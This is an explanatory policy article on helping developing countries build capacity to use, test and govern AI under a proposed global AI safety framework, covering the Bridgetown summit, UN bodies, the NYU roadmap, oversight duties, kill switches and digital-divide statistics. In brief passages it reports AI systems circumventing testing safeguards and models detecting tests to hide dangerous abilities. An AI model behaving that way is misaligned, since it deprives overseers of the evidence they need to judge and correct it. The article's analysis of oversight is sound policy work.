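# Capacity-building for developing countries as a condition of a fair global AI framework

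## What is being proposed, and in what sense is help a condition?

In debates over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI), capacity-building means help that leaves a country better able to use, build, test and govern AI itself. The help may be training, institutions, data, money or compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run AI systems). Under some proposals for a global AI framework, richer states would lead in making the most advanced AI safe and would help developing countries build this capacity. Supporters describe the help as a condition of a fair framework, a phrase that can mean at least three things.

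The idea came before governments in a fairly concrete form on 23 November 2026, when Barbados and the United Nations co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. At its close the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report, the framework would include:

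- safety measures that countries hold in common
- similar methods of testing from one country to the next
- explicit standards and safeguards
- a minimum level of transparency
- evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models by independent parties
- help for every country in applying all of this.

Five of the six items concern AI systems and the companies that make them, while the last concerns countries. Without it, the others would have little effect in a state that has nobody to run a test or interpret the result.

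It is less clear how firm a commitment Guterres wants. On the same day, he asked states "to develop within the next year" a framework with independent oversight, a much larger request than starting talks (Grenada Chronicle, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital and emerging technologies, had kept expectations low, saying that the framework is neither a treaty nor regulation and that countries would use it to build their own national safety infrastructure (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). At the closing press conference, a reporter noted that such a framework would not be binding and asked whether small states also need enforceable rules (Verum Signal, *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference*, 2026). In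 his reply, Guterres turned to the COP31 climate talks, which had collapsed in Antalya the day before, and blamed the failure on pressure from the fossil fuel industry.

The organisers did not plan a negotiated outcome, and the summit instead issued an appeal, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the Call urges governments, the private sector, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies jointly provide countries with a basic level of compute through regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do much of AI's computation. The summit endorsed helping these countries, but in Xinhua's account the Call does not single out any group of states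 that should pay.

The safety half of the arrangement had already drawn support from some richer states. In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, jointly issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. President Emmanuel Macron of France had gathered 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders behind a separate Paris Call for AI Security. The Bridgetown summit addressed the distribution of AI's benefits as well as control. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), the Finnish transport and communications ministry took from the summit the message that people should govern AI well and that its benefits should reach people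 more evenly.

### Who is meant, and what the terms cover

"Richer states" is a loose label for high-income states and others whose AI industries are large enough to lead on safety or pay for help. Whether China belongs among them is disputed. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites International Telecommunication Union figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. China is one of two leaders on that measure, though Beijing calls it a developing country. "Developing countries" are low- and middle-income countries, which many writers call the "Global South" or "Global Majority". They have little in common in AI. In the same figures, India has at least five computing hubs, while more than 150 countries have none.

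Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough compute can run and adapt it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do and how safely it behaves. Benefit-sharing is broader than capacity-building, since it covers any access to AI resources, AI systems or the income from them. A country that receives a cheap subscription to a foreign chatbot shares in the benefits but may be no better able to judge whether the chatbot is safe. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on financing AI capacity sets out the least that every country needs, usually called minimum capacity: basic skills, compute, data, models and a national strategy.

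States that receive help with evaluating AI can also help make it safe. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises Guterres's opening speech at Bridgetown, in which he asked for evaluations that countries can compare, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. He also asked for stronger national capacity to test whether systems work safely in local settings. A laboratory in London or San Francisco may miss a failure that appears only in a Caribbean creole. So some of the safety work has to happen in developing countries, and help with testing there also adds to everyone's knowledge of the system.

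### Three meanings of "condition"

If the framework asked every state to report serious AI incidents, some low-income countries might have no team that could detect one. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

Someone who calls help a condition may mean that it would be unfair to demand the reports without helping to pay for the team. This moral claim can be called a **fairness condition**. It depends on what richer states owe, and it could hold even if the country signed without complaint. Environmental agreements contain a related principle, common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty but owe different amounts depending on their contribution to the problem and their means. Guterres was speaking in similar moral terms at Bridgetown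 when he said that AI must reduce inequalities. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, came close to the same claim. According to the Chinese-language report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), she called safety and inclusion inseparable because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people.

Mottley's reason also supports a different claim, that without help the country will stay out of the framework, or will sign and then fail to comply. This **participation condition** is a prediction about behaviour, so the record of earlier agreements can provide evidence for or against it. A government may be unable to comply or unwilling to, and the remedies differ. If it is unable, it needs the incident team, and the relevant sum is the incremental cost, meaning the extra cost of following the agreement's rules. An unwilling government needs a reason to sign,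 and a free incident team may not be enough if it expects the rules to slow its own industry or favour foreign firms. The last item on Guterres's list, support so that every country can put the measures into practice, addresses inability but offers rather little to a reluctant government.

**Conditionality** reverses the demand, so the developing country has to act before it receives help. For example, a donor might pay for the incident team only after the country has passed a reporting law or met some other target.

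These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true when another is false. Richer states might owe poor countries nothing and still find it worth paying them to sign. Poor countries might join a framework that treats them badly because they fear losing access to models or markets, in which case participation is high but the fairness condition fails. Attaching conditions to help can fit well with a bargain in which each side gives something to get something. It fits less well with a debt, because a debtor does not normally get to add new terms to repayment. Even a donor who owes the money, though, can reasonably expect the recipient to spend the incident team's budget on the incident team.

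Two further uses of the word "condition" came from Bridgetown, and they fit none of these senses. Macron argued that agreement to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets. That resembles conditionality, except that it would withhold trade instead of help. allAfrica reports that Mottley wanted an off switch for foreign AI models to be a condition of sale, which a buyer would set for a seller. Neither proposal is about capacity-building as such, though a small state would still need people who could tell when to use the switch.

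### How the UN arrived at this point

UN documents paired safety with help two years before Bridgetown. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI: 78/265, titled "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable ...", and 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. The resolutions differed from much of the AI diplomacy of the time because every UN member has a seat in the Assembly.

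*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's AI Advisory Body, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Guterres had convened the body, a group of experts, in October 2023. The report found that seven countries were parties to all seven initiatives, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were parties to none. Speeches and papers have continued to cite the figure of 118, and Camelli and de Mooij used it as recently as January 2026. The count does not cover all AI governance, because the advisory body left out the two Assembly resolutions and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It is good evidence that a small group wrote most of the early rules outside the UN. But it does not show whether the 118 countries wanted to join or what kept them out, so it bears more on the fairness condition than on the participation condition.

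The advisory body recommended an independent scientific panel, a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year, and a network of training and research centres. The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, and shorter studies when new risks appeared. The network would make expertise, compute and training data available to people who lacked them. The members thought it unrealistic to promise compute that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire, and proposed instead to "put a floor under the AI divide". They also argued that a country needs some baseline of skill whether it buys, borrows or builds its AI, because it has to understand what a system can and cannot do and handle the risks particular to its own setting.

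Member states included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future, which they adopted at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies evidence on risks and opportunities, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments, companies, scientists and civil society a place to discuss it. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from and the dialogue gives every country a voice (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

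The Assembly designed the dialogue as an informal, non-negotiating meeting, which gives countries a voice but not a vote. It takes place two days a year, alongside summits that would happen anyway. The process gets no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff. Capacity-building is firmly on the agenda. According to the United Nations, the mandate covers gaps in AI capacity, access to AI applications, and high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries. It also covers open-source software, open data and open AI models.

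The first dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that Guterres named four priorities, safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, and that the scientific panel presented a preliminary report the same day, warning that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the two resolutions of 2024, which went before the whole Assembly. The remark makes more sense if he meant dedicated AI forums, and it then broadly agrees with the advisory body's count.

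Some of those who spoke for developing countries at Geneva wanted more than representation and funding. Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for an AI paradigm led by the Global South and rooted in human rights and respect for planetary boundaries (*Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). On that view, a framework could pay for every incident team in the world and still fail the fairness condition if richer states kept deciding what AI is for.

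Neither Geneva nor Bridgetown settled where states would negotiate a framework. Guterres wants one within a year, but the dialogue, the only universal forum devoted to AI governance, cannot negotiate it under its current mandate. States would have to give the dialogue a new mandate or negotiate elsewhere. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and the UN had not selected his successor by the day of the summit. The United States and China are competing for the lead in AI research. The UN had expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts in Bridgetown, which shows interest but falls well short of commitment.

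### A worked proposal: the NYU roadmap

The fullest attempt to combine risk management and access in one instrument predates both meetings. In January 2026, Thibault Camelli and Joris de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation published, with funding from Norway, a proposal for a Global AI Governance Roadmap. The roadmap is a single framework that governments could negotiate and carry out, with six annexes grouped under three pillars.

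| Pillar | Annex | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risks | I. Frontier AI evaluation | Common tests, shared risk categories, thresholds for disclosure, baseline transparency |
| Managing risks | II. Information integrity | A declaration on content authenticity, election safeguards and the duties of platforms |
| Distributing rewards | III. Capacity and access | Regional hubs, shared compute, multilingual datasets, a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme |
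| Distributing rewards | IV. AI in public administration | Minimum standards for procurement, audits and human oversight, including for contractors |
| Aligning rules | V. Regulatory interoperability | Minimum documentation, templates for mutual recognition, a UN platform to assist |
| Aligning rules | VI. Institutions | A map of existing bodies and three models for coordinating them |

The proposed bargain has two parts. Annex I would have the scientific panel and national regulators develop a common way of testing frontier models, and Annex III would give countries outside the few AI producers some of the means to take part. Camelli and de Mooij put both in the same document so that capacity is "not an afterthought". Drawing on the advisory body's findings, they argue that compute, data and talent are concentrated in a few states and firms, while the consequences of AI cross borders. Rules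 written by a club of producers would reflect the club's power, and they argue that only the UN can bring together those who build AI, those who regulate it and those who live with the results.

They support the single-document design by claiming that work on climate change, migration and health advanced only when states gathered scattered initiatives into one agreement with annexes. The climate case only partly supports this claim. A framework did bring nearly every state into one process, but that process had just broken down in Antalya when delegates met in Bridgetown. One document can help keep two subjects on the same agenda, but it cannot make governments agree about either.

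The timetable is ambitious. The Roadmap would take shape across the first two dialogues, with the months between July 2026 and May 2027 used to narrow disagreements and prepare texts. Guterres's deadline would fall about six months after the second dialogue. Yet the two authors describe the dialogue as a non-negotiating format, and parts of their plan, such as the declaration in Annex II, require negotiation. The dialogue could prepare drafts, but some other body would have to adopt them.

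The roadmap also links its pillars weakly, because the trust fund or credit scheme is voluntary. Putting Annexes I and III in one framework satisfies the fairness condition on paper, and the regional hubs would help with the "cannot" version of the participation condition. But a richer state could accept the common tests and contribute nothing to the access annex. Developing countries might then be preparing the Annex V documentation while the Annex III hubs still lacked donors.

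## What would leading on safety require of richer states?

If safety leadership is richer states' side of a bargain, the countries on the other side need a way to tell whether richer states are providing it. "Leading on safety" therefore has to mean specific duties that outsiders can check. For example, the common tests in Camelli and de Mooij's roadmap would mean little until governments settled when the tests happen, who runs them and who sees the results.

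### How far safeguards lag

The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released their *Preliminary Report* a few days before the Geneva dialogue. According to the UN's page for the report, its central warning is that safeguards are lagging.

The growth in AI's capabilities is easy to document. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, top scores rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. The panel also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could finish doubled every four to seven months.

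Safeguards have no comparable score, so the panel's case rests largely on the limits of testing. Frontier developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models' training data may have included the answers to public tests. Other models score so close to full marks that the test no longer distinguishes a very capable model from a better one. A model may also detect that it is being tested and hide a dangerous ability, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties assess rigorously, and concludes that assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

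The warning is a judgement about missing methods, and nobody has measured the size of the gap. The panel reviews existing research and has to report every year, while the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete an assessment. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, makes that comparison in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* and points out that the slower cycle allows more review. He also notes that four of the panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. That is a fair concern about independence, though the panel's criticism of developers for assessing their own work doesn't read much like industry lobbying.

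Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The panel describes a dilemma in which governments need evidence before they act, but the evidence may arrive too late to be useful. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. If he is right, some of the duties have to apply before a model is released to the public, when no one can yet show that it has harmed anyone.

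### Five duties that an outsider could check

| Duty | What another country could check |
|---|---|
| Test frontier systems before and after release | The dates of the tests, the thresholds that testers fixed beforehand, and whether testing continued |
| Keep oversight independent | Who chose and paid the testers, what access they had, and who could delay a release |
| Report incidents to other governments | Which governments heard about an incident, and how soon |
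| Test in the languages of importing countries | The languages and local uses that the published results cover |
| Accept liability for harm abroad | Whether a foreign victim can bring a claim and collect damages |

Developers already do a good deal of testing before release. According to the panel, the leading ones have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. No outside body verifies these thresholds against a common standard. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release by agreement with the developers. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models, but it leaves that evaluation to the developers.

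Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the safety discussions at the Geneva dialogue. Their article, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), argues for a stricter version, in which developers would release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds.

Testing after release is even patchier. Developers could publish anonymised patterns of use and collect reports from users, but the panel found no common standard for analysing such data while protecting privacy. The developer of an open-weight model may have no such data, because people can download the model and run it where the developer can't see how it is used. A duty that falls only on the developer's home state would miss those copies, so the countries where they run would have to do some of the monitoring.

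**Independent oversight** depends heavily on access. One promising technique trains a small program to read a model's internal activity and predict whether the model is being honest. Outside evaluators cannot use it on a closed model without much deeper access than ordinary customers get. Testers who can only type questions into the public version therefore have limited independence. The panel describes the institutions that could do this work as embryonic, and it says that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Several of the richer states presumed to lead on safety would therefore have to build their own expertise first.

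Incident reporting has some foundations. The panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market will have to report serious incidents, and that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain independent incident databases. But the EU reports go to European authorities, and a public database helps a foreign government only after someone has made the incident public.

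Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most did better on institutions and organisation than on evaluation, verification or accountability. The method would miss confidential channels between governments, and results for 24 countries are not a world ranking. Even so, if most of these countries lack a stable way to collect incident reports at home, they will have little information to share with countries such as Barbados or Kenya.

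Xinhua reported that Guterres's request at the Barbados summit covered near misses as well as serious incidents. Including near misses makes the duty to report harder to enforce, because a near miss leaves no injured party to complain if it goes unreported.

A home-country test is most likely to mislead an importer about how a model behaves in other languages. The panel found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but AI development and evaluation reflect only a small fraction of them. The panel estimates that over 1,000 now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion, so development and evaluation could extend well beyond English without covering every language.

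Translating an English test would catch only part of the problem. In the panel's example, an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use local languages and mobile money platforms, so a tester would need to know both the languages and how people there send money. Some government institutes have begun this work. In 2025, Singapore's institute led a joint exercise that tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. A serious duty would make such tests a routine part of release in any country where the developer sells, with results that the buyer can read.

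**Liability for harm abroad** is the least developed of the five. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies from 9 December 2026, but it covers only products on the EU market. A person in Dakar harmed by a system sold only in Senegal could not rely on it. A workable duty would let that person sue where the developer has its assets, or require the developer to keep insurance that pays out in Senegal. The claimant would still have to prove what the system did, and the developer often holds the records. Liability would give firms a reason to test carefully where no regulator is watching, but only if claims have some chance of succeeding.

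### Do the presumed leaders lead?

The United States and China have most of the frontier developers, but so far they have been the least willing to take on such duties through the UN, or have been the least clear about whether they would. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the scientific panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States objected that the UN was overreaching. Two American and two Chinese scientists nevertheless serve on the panel in a personal capacity.

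The American position did not soften much as the year went on. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reported that Guterres raised the alarm in September after President Donald Trump had played down the danger from AI. AI companies, meanwhile, were increasingly calling for slower development. This partly reversed the usual picture, in which governments press reluctant firms to be careful.

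In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported the claim, but no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Of these measures, the incident channel comes closest to fulfilling one of the five duties. Its value to a third country depends on whether the United States or China shares the information, and nothing announced so far obliges either to do so.

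Chinese institutions are also researching the subject. The readiness study by Qiao and colleagues came out of a World Internet Conference programme, with co-leads from Renmin University, a Beijing AI safety institute and Cambridge. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei staff contributed. It recommends comparable safety evaluations, joint responses to incidents, and evaluation tools that more countries can use, which is quite close to what Guterres asked for. But the writers state that they speak for no country, so their recommendations are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

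Smaller and middle-sized states have been more forthcoming. The Finnish–Norwegian call makes three demands, in the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
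- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The second demand makes help for other regions part of the safety programme, which brings the call unusually close to the bargain this framework would need. The first signatories came from 20 states and the European Commission. They included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, so the call was not a purely northern project. The governments of the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom were not on that list. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the Bridgetown summit heeded the call, Telecompaper reported. Finland and Norway can bring governments together, but they cannot make a company in California open a model to testers.

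The Paris Call, which leaders and companies signed on 9 November 2026, involves AI developers more directly. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Later reports gave higher totals of 18 leaders and 11 from the industry, which may include people who joined afterwards. Sierra Leone was the only low-income country on the original list. Neither Google nor any Chinese company signed.

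Of the five duties, the Paris text is strongest on testing and weakest on liability. Signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository. An importing country could use these findings. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support qualified independent evaluators, but only "as appropriate" and in line with existing practice, which leaves a company plenty of room to refuse. The Finnish–Norwegian call asks for mandatory tests and sufficient access.

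The Paris signatories recognised the value of governments sharing timely information about incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. On liability, policymakers recognised a need for clear responsibilities after large-scale damage, including where harm crosses borders. This doesn't commit anyone to pay, and the limit to large-scale damage excludes the person in Dakar. The text includes little about testing in particular languages, though it calls for methods and results to be accessible to countries in different regions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks teeth, which seems right about enforcement. Still, some leading American developers made promises under the call even though their government did not sign it, and anyone can later compare those promises with what the companies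 do.

For the technical work, the signatories look partly to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI safety institutes and similar bodies. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only developing country. American membership made technical cooperation possible outside the UN, and a small group of specialists can probably agree on a test faster than the General Assembly could. But most importing countries would receive the network's methods without helping to choose what it tests.

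### When a few states lead, do they also control?

The broader objection is that states that test the models, hold the results and decide when a danger is serious enough to act would have considerable power over everyone else's access to AI. They might describe a commercial rival as unsafe, or ignore a failure that mainly affects foreigners. Guterres himself warned in Bridgetown that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica. A safety regime controlled by a few states could add to that transfer.

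The argument for giving richer states more safety duties starts with where developers are. In 2025, by the panel's count, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models and those in China 35, against 13 in the rest of the world. The United States also had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 percent. Private firms produced 91 percent of the notable models. Inspecting a model before release requires access to it where it is held, and only a government with authority over the developer can compel it to grant that access. If a rule assigned these duties equally to all UN members, most would have no occasion to carry them out.

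This reply is convincing about who must act, but it leaves open who should choose the thresholds, see the results and decide what follows from them. American officials could inspect a model in San Francisco against limits that a much wider group of countries had agreed on, then send their findings to the governments whose citizens will use it. Some details would have to stay confidential, because a full account of how a model helps with a cyberattack would be useful to attackers, but that is a poor reason to keep importing countries from knowing whether the model passed.

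Industry's proposals are closer to the narrower arrangement. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three backed independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about Washington's role. Such a body would have authority over many of the most important developers, which no UN institution has. It would also make the safety of models in Kenya or Barbados depend on one government's priorities and continued interest.

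Finlay and Bogantes Zamora prefer a common UN baseline built from existing texts such as the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. They also want a trust fund so that poorer governments and researchers can attend the discussions. Borrowing existing rules saves time. But the OECD and the G7 are made up mostly of rich states, so a baseline that relied mainly on their texts would carry over choices that most developing countries had no part in.

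Wider control also has risks, as the negotiations over the scientific panel show. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative and governance guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. The Global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. Northern states had a reasonable point about scientific independence, since a panel that has to please governments may leave out awkward findings. Similarly, many states could sensibly agree on a testing body's rules and thresholds, but no state, large or small, should be able to edit its test results.

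### Mottley's off switch

Mia Mottley wants countries that depend on others for AI safety work to have some power of their own. At Bridgetown she said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She has also demanded an off switch, which would let a country that buys a foreign model shut it down.

In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) define a kill switch as a means for an organisation to quickly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. Engineers have long used such devices in refineries and chemical plants. How a kill switch would work for a country using an AI model depends on where the model runs. If a foreign company runs it in a data centre abroad, the buyer could block the connection or hold the company to a contract that requires it to stop the service. If a ministry runs an open-weight model on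 its own servers, it can turn off its own copy. In both cases, the model keeps running everywhere else.

The British government rejected a national switch for this reason in September 2026. Campaigners wanted the state to have a last-resort power to shut down dangerous AI, but the Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) explains that blocking a dangerous model at home would achieve little if it remained available abroad or someone developed a similar one there. This is a good argument against relying on a switch to stop an attack from outside. It is much weaker against Mottley's proposal if the worry is a system used inside the country, such as one that wrongly refuses benefit claims. Cutting that system off would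 stop the harm even if the same model kept running in London.

A seller may also be able to shut off the service. The shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call are for developers to use on models they control, and the panel warns that the ability to withdraw computing support gives coercive power. A contract might therefore let Barbados leave at any time but still allow the company, or its government, to end the service without warning. Open-weight models avoid part of this danger because the producer cannot revoke a copy that a country already holds, but they create another because users can remove the safeguards and the producer cannot step in.

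For Mottley's demand to work as a duty on richer states, those states would have to require their companies to accept the buyer's switch and to give fair notice before using their own switches. The buyer would also need the legal authority to use its switch and a fallback for when it does, since a hospital that cuts off the model reading its scans still has patients who need those scans read.

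## What do developing countries lack, and which help closes the gap?

A hospital can switch off a faulty AI model only if somebody there notices the fault. In many developing countries, people who can do this are harder to find than AI models, since anyone with a phone and a data plan can use a chatbot. The scientific panel took a similar view in its brief on AI capacity-building, published just before the Bridgetown summit. According to the summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, access to AI does not in itself ensure that a country can benefit from it. Expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the capacity to evaluate and govern AI also matter, and a count of chips, models or trainees leaves out much of this.

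### How large the gap is

Internet connection is the easiest part of the gap to measure. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026) estimates that 76 percent of the world's people use the internet and 2 billion do not. The Chinese-language report *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026) breaks the same statistics down by income, and the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) compares basic digital skills. Boechat (2026) reports in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* that the panel's brief compares how many working-age people use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

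| Measure | Better-off group | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet use, 2026 | 93% (high-income countries) | 32% (low-income countries) |
| Mobile phone ownership, 2026 | over 95% (high-income) | 57% (low-income) |
| 5G coverage of the population, 2026 | 86% (high-income) | 4% (low-income) |
| Basic digital skills | 66% (high-income) | under 5% (low-income) |
| Use of generative AI, April–June 2026 | 28.8% (Global North) | 16.2% (Global South) |

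The gaps in internet use and basic digital skills are about equal in percentage points, but the skills gap is much larger as a ratio. People in high-income countries are about three times as likely as those in low-income countries to be online, and more than 13 times as likely to have basic digital skills. Building mobile masts alone would leave much of the problem unsolved. The World Bank put internet use in low-income countries at 27 percent in late 2025, so the 32 percent figure implies a five-point rise in a year, which would be very fast. ITU revises its past estimates, so part of the rise may come from better data rather than new users.

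The figures for AI use are rougher still. They appear to come from the quarter after Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which put use at 27.5 percent in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South. If so, the gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points in three months while the ratio stayed at about 1.8 to 1, so whether it is widening depends on the measure used. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft extrapolates from anonymised activity on its own platforms to the whole population, with weaker coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The method probably also works less well where most people go online by phone and few own a computer that runs Microsoft software. It also counts a person who tried a chatbot once the same as one who uses it all day.

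AI use also varies widely within the Global South. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report* found that it was rising in middle-income countries but remained very limited in low-income ones. In some of the least developed countries in Africa and Asia, fewer than one working-age person in ten used AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*.

Compute is much more concentrated than AI use. By the World Bank's count, low- and middle-income countries, which then included China, hold 23 percent of the world's data-centre capacity. According to the panel's July figures, all countries outside the United States and China together have about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. France and Brazil are both short of compute by this standard, though France can more easily pay to rent it.

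Data and institutions are harder to compare across countries. The World Bank notes that most training data is still in English. The Secretary-General's report on financing, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), adds that many countries struggle to collect and maintain data in their own languages, or for fields such as farming and health. The same report uses a Stanford University index to show that 59 percent of UN member states, and 84 percent of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024. The panel's July report found that fewer than a third of developing countries had one, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Having a strategy is weak evidence of capacity, because many governments that have one have not worked out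 how to implement it.

The ability to test AI is the part of the gap that matters most for safety, but it is harder to measure. Boechat reports OECD figures showing that 83 percent of the organisation's mostly rich members have a body responsible for AI governance in the public sector, but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before a system goes into use. A donor could therefore pay for a new AI office in a developing country without anyone there testing AI systems.

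These shortages tend to reinforce one another. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in remarks the UN published with the panel's July report that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". Where these are missing, he added, the same technology can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems others built without them in mind.

### Using AI, building it and governing it

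Suppose a health ministry wants a phone service that answers rural nurses' questions in the country's main language. Nurses need the capacity to use AI, which here means a signal, a phone and enough training to recognise a doubtful answer. Somebody needs the capacity to build it, by adapting a model to the language and to the drugs that local clinics stock. Somebody also needs the capacity to govern it, by deciding what tests the service must pass, who hears about a dangerous answer, and when to shut the service down.

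A country can have a lot of one kind of AI capacity and little of another. In early 2026 the United Arab Emirates led Microsoft's ranking of AI use, with 70.1 percent of working-age people using it. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3 percent, although its institutions had produced more than half of the notable models of 2025.

Safety depends mainly on the capacity to govern. To run comparable tests and report incidents under a framework, states need testers, investigators and officials with legal powers, none of whom has to train a frontier model. Wider use of AI without more capacity to govern it could make a country less safe, because more clinics would rely on a system that nobody had checked.

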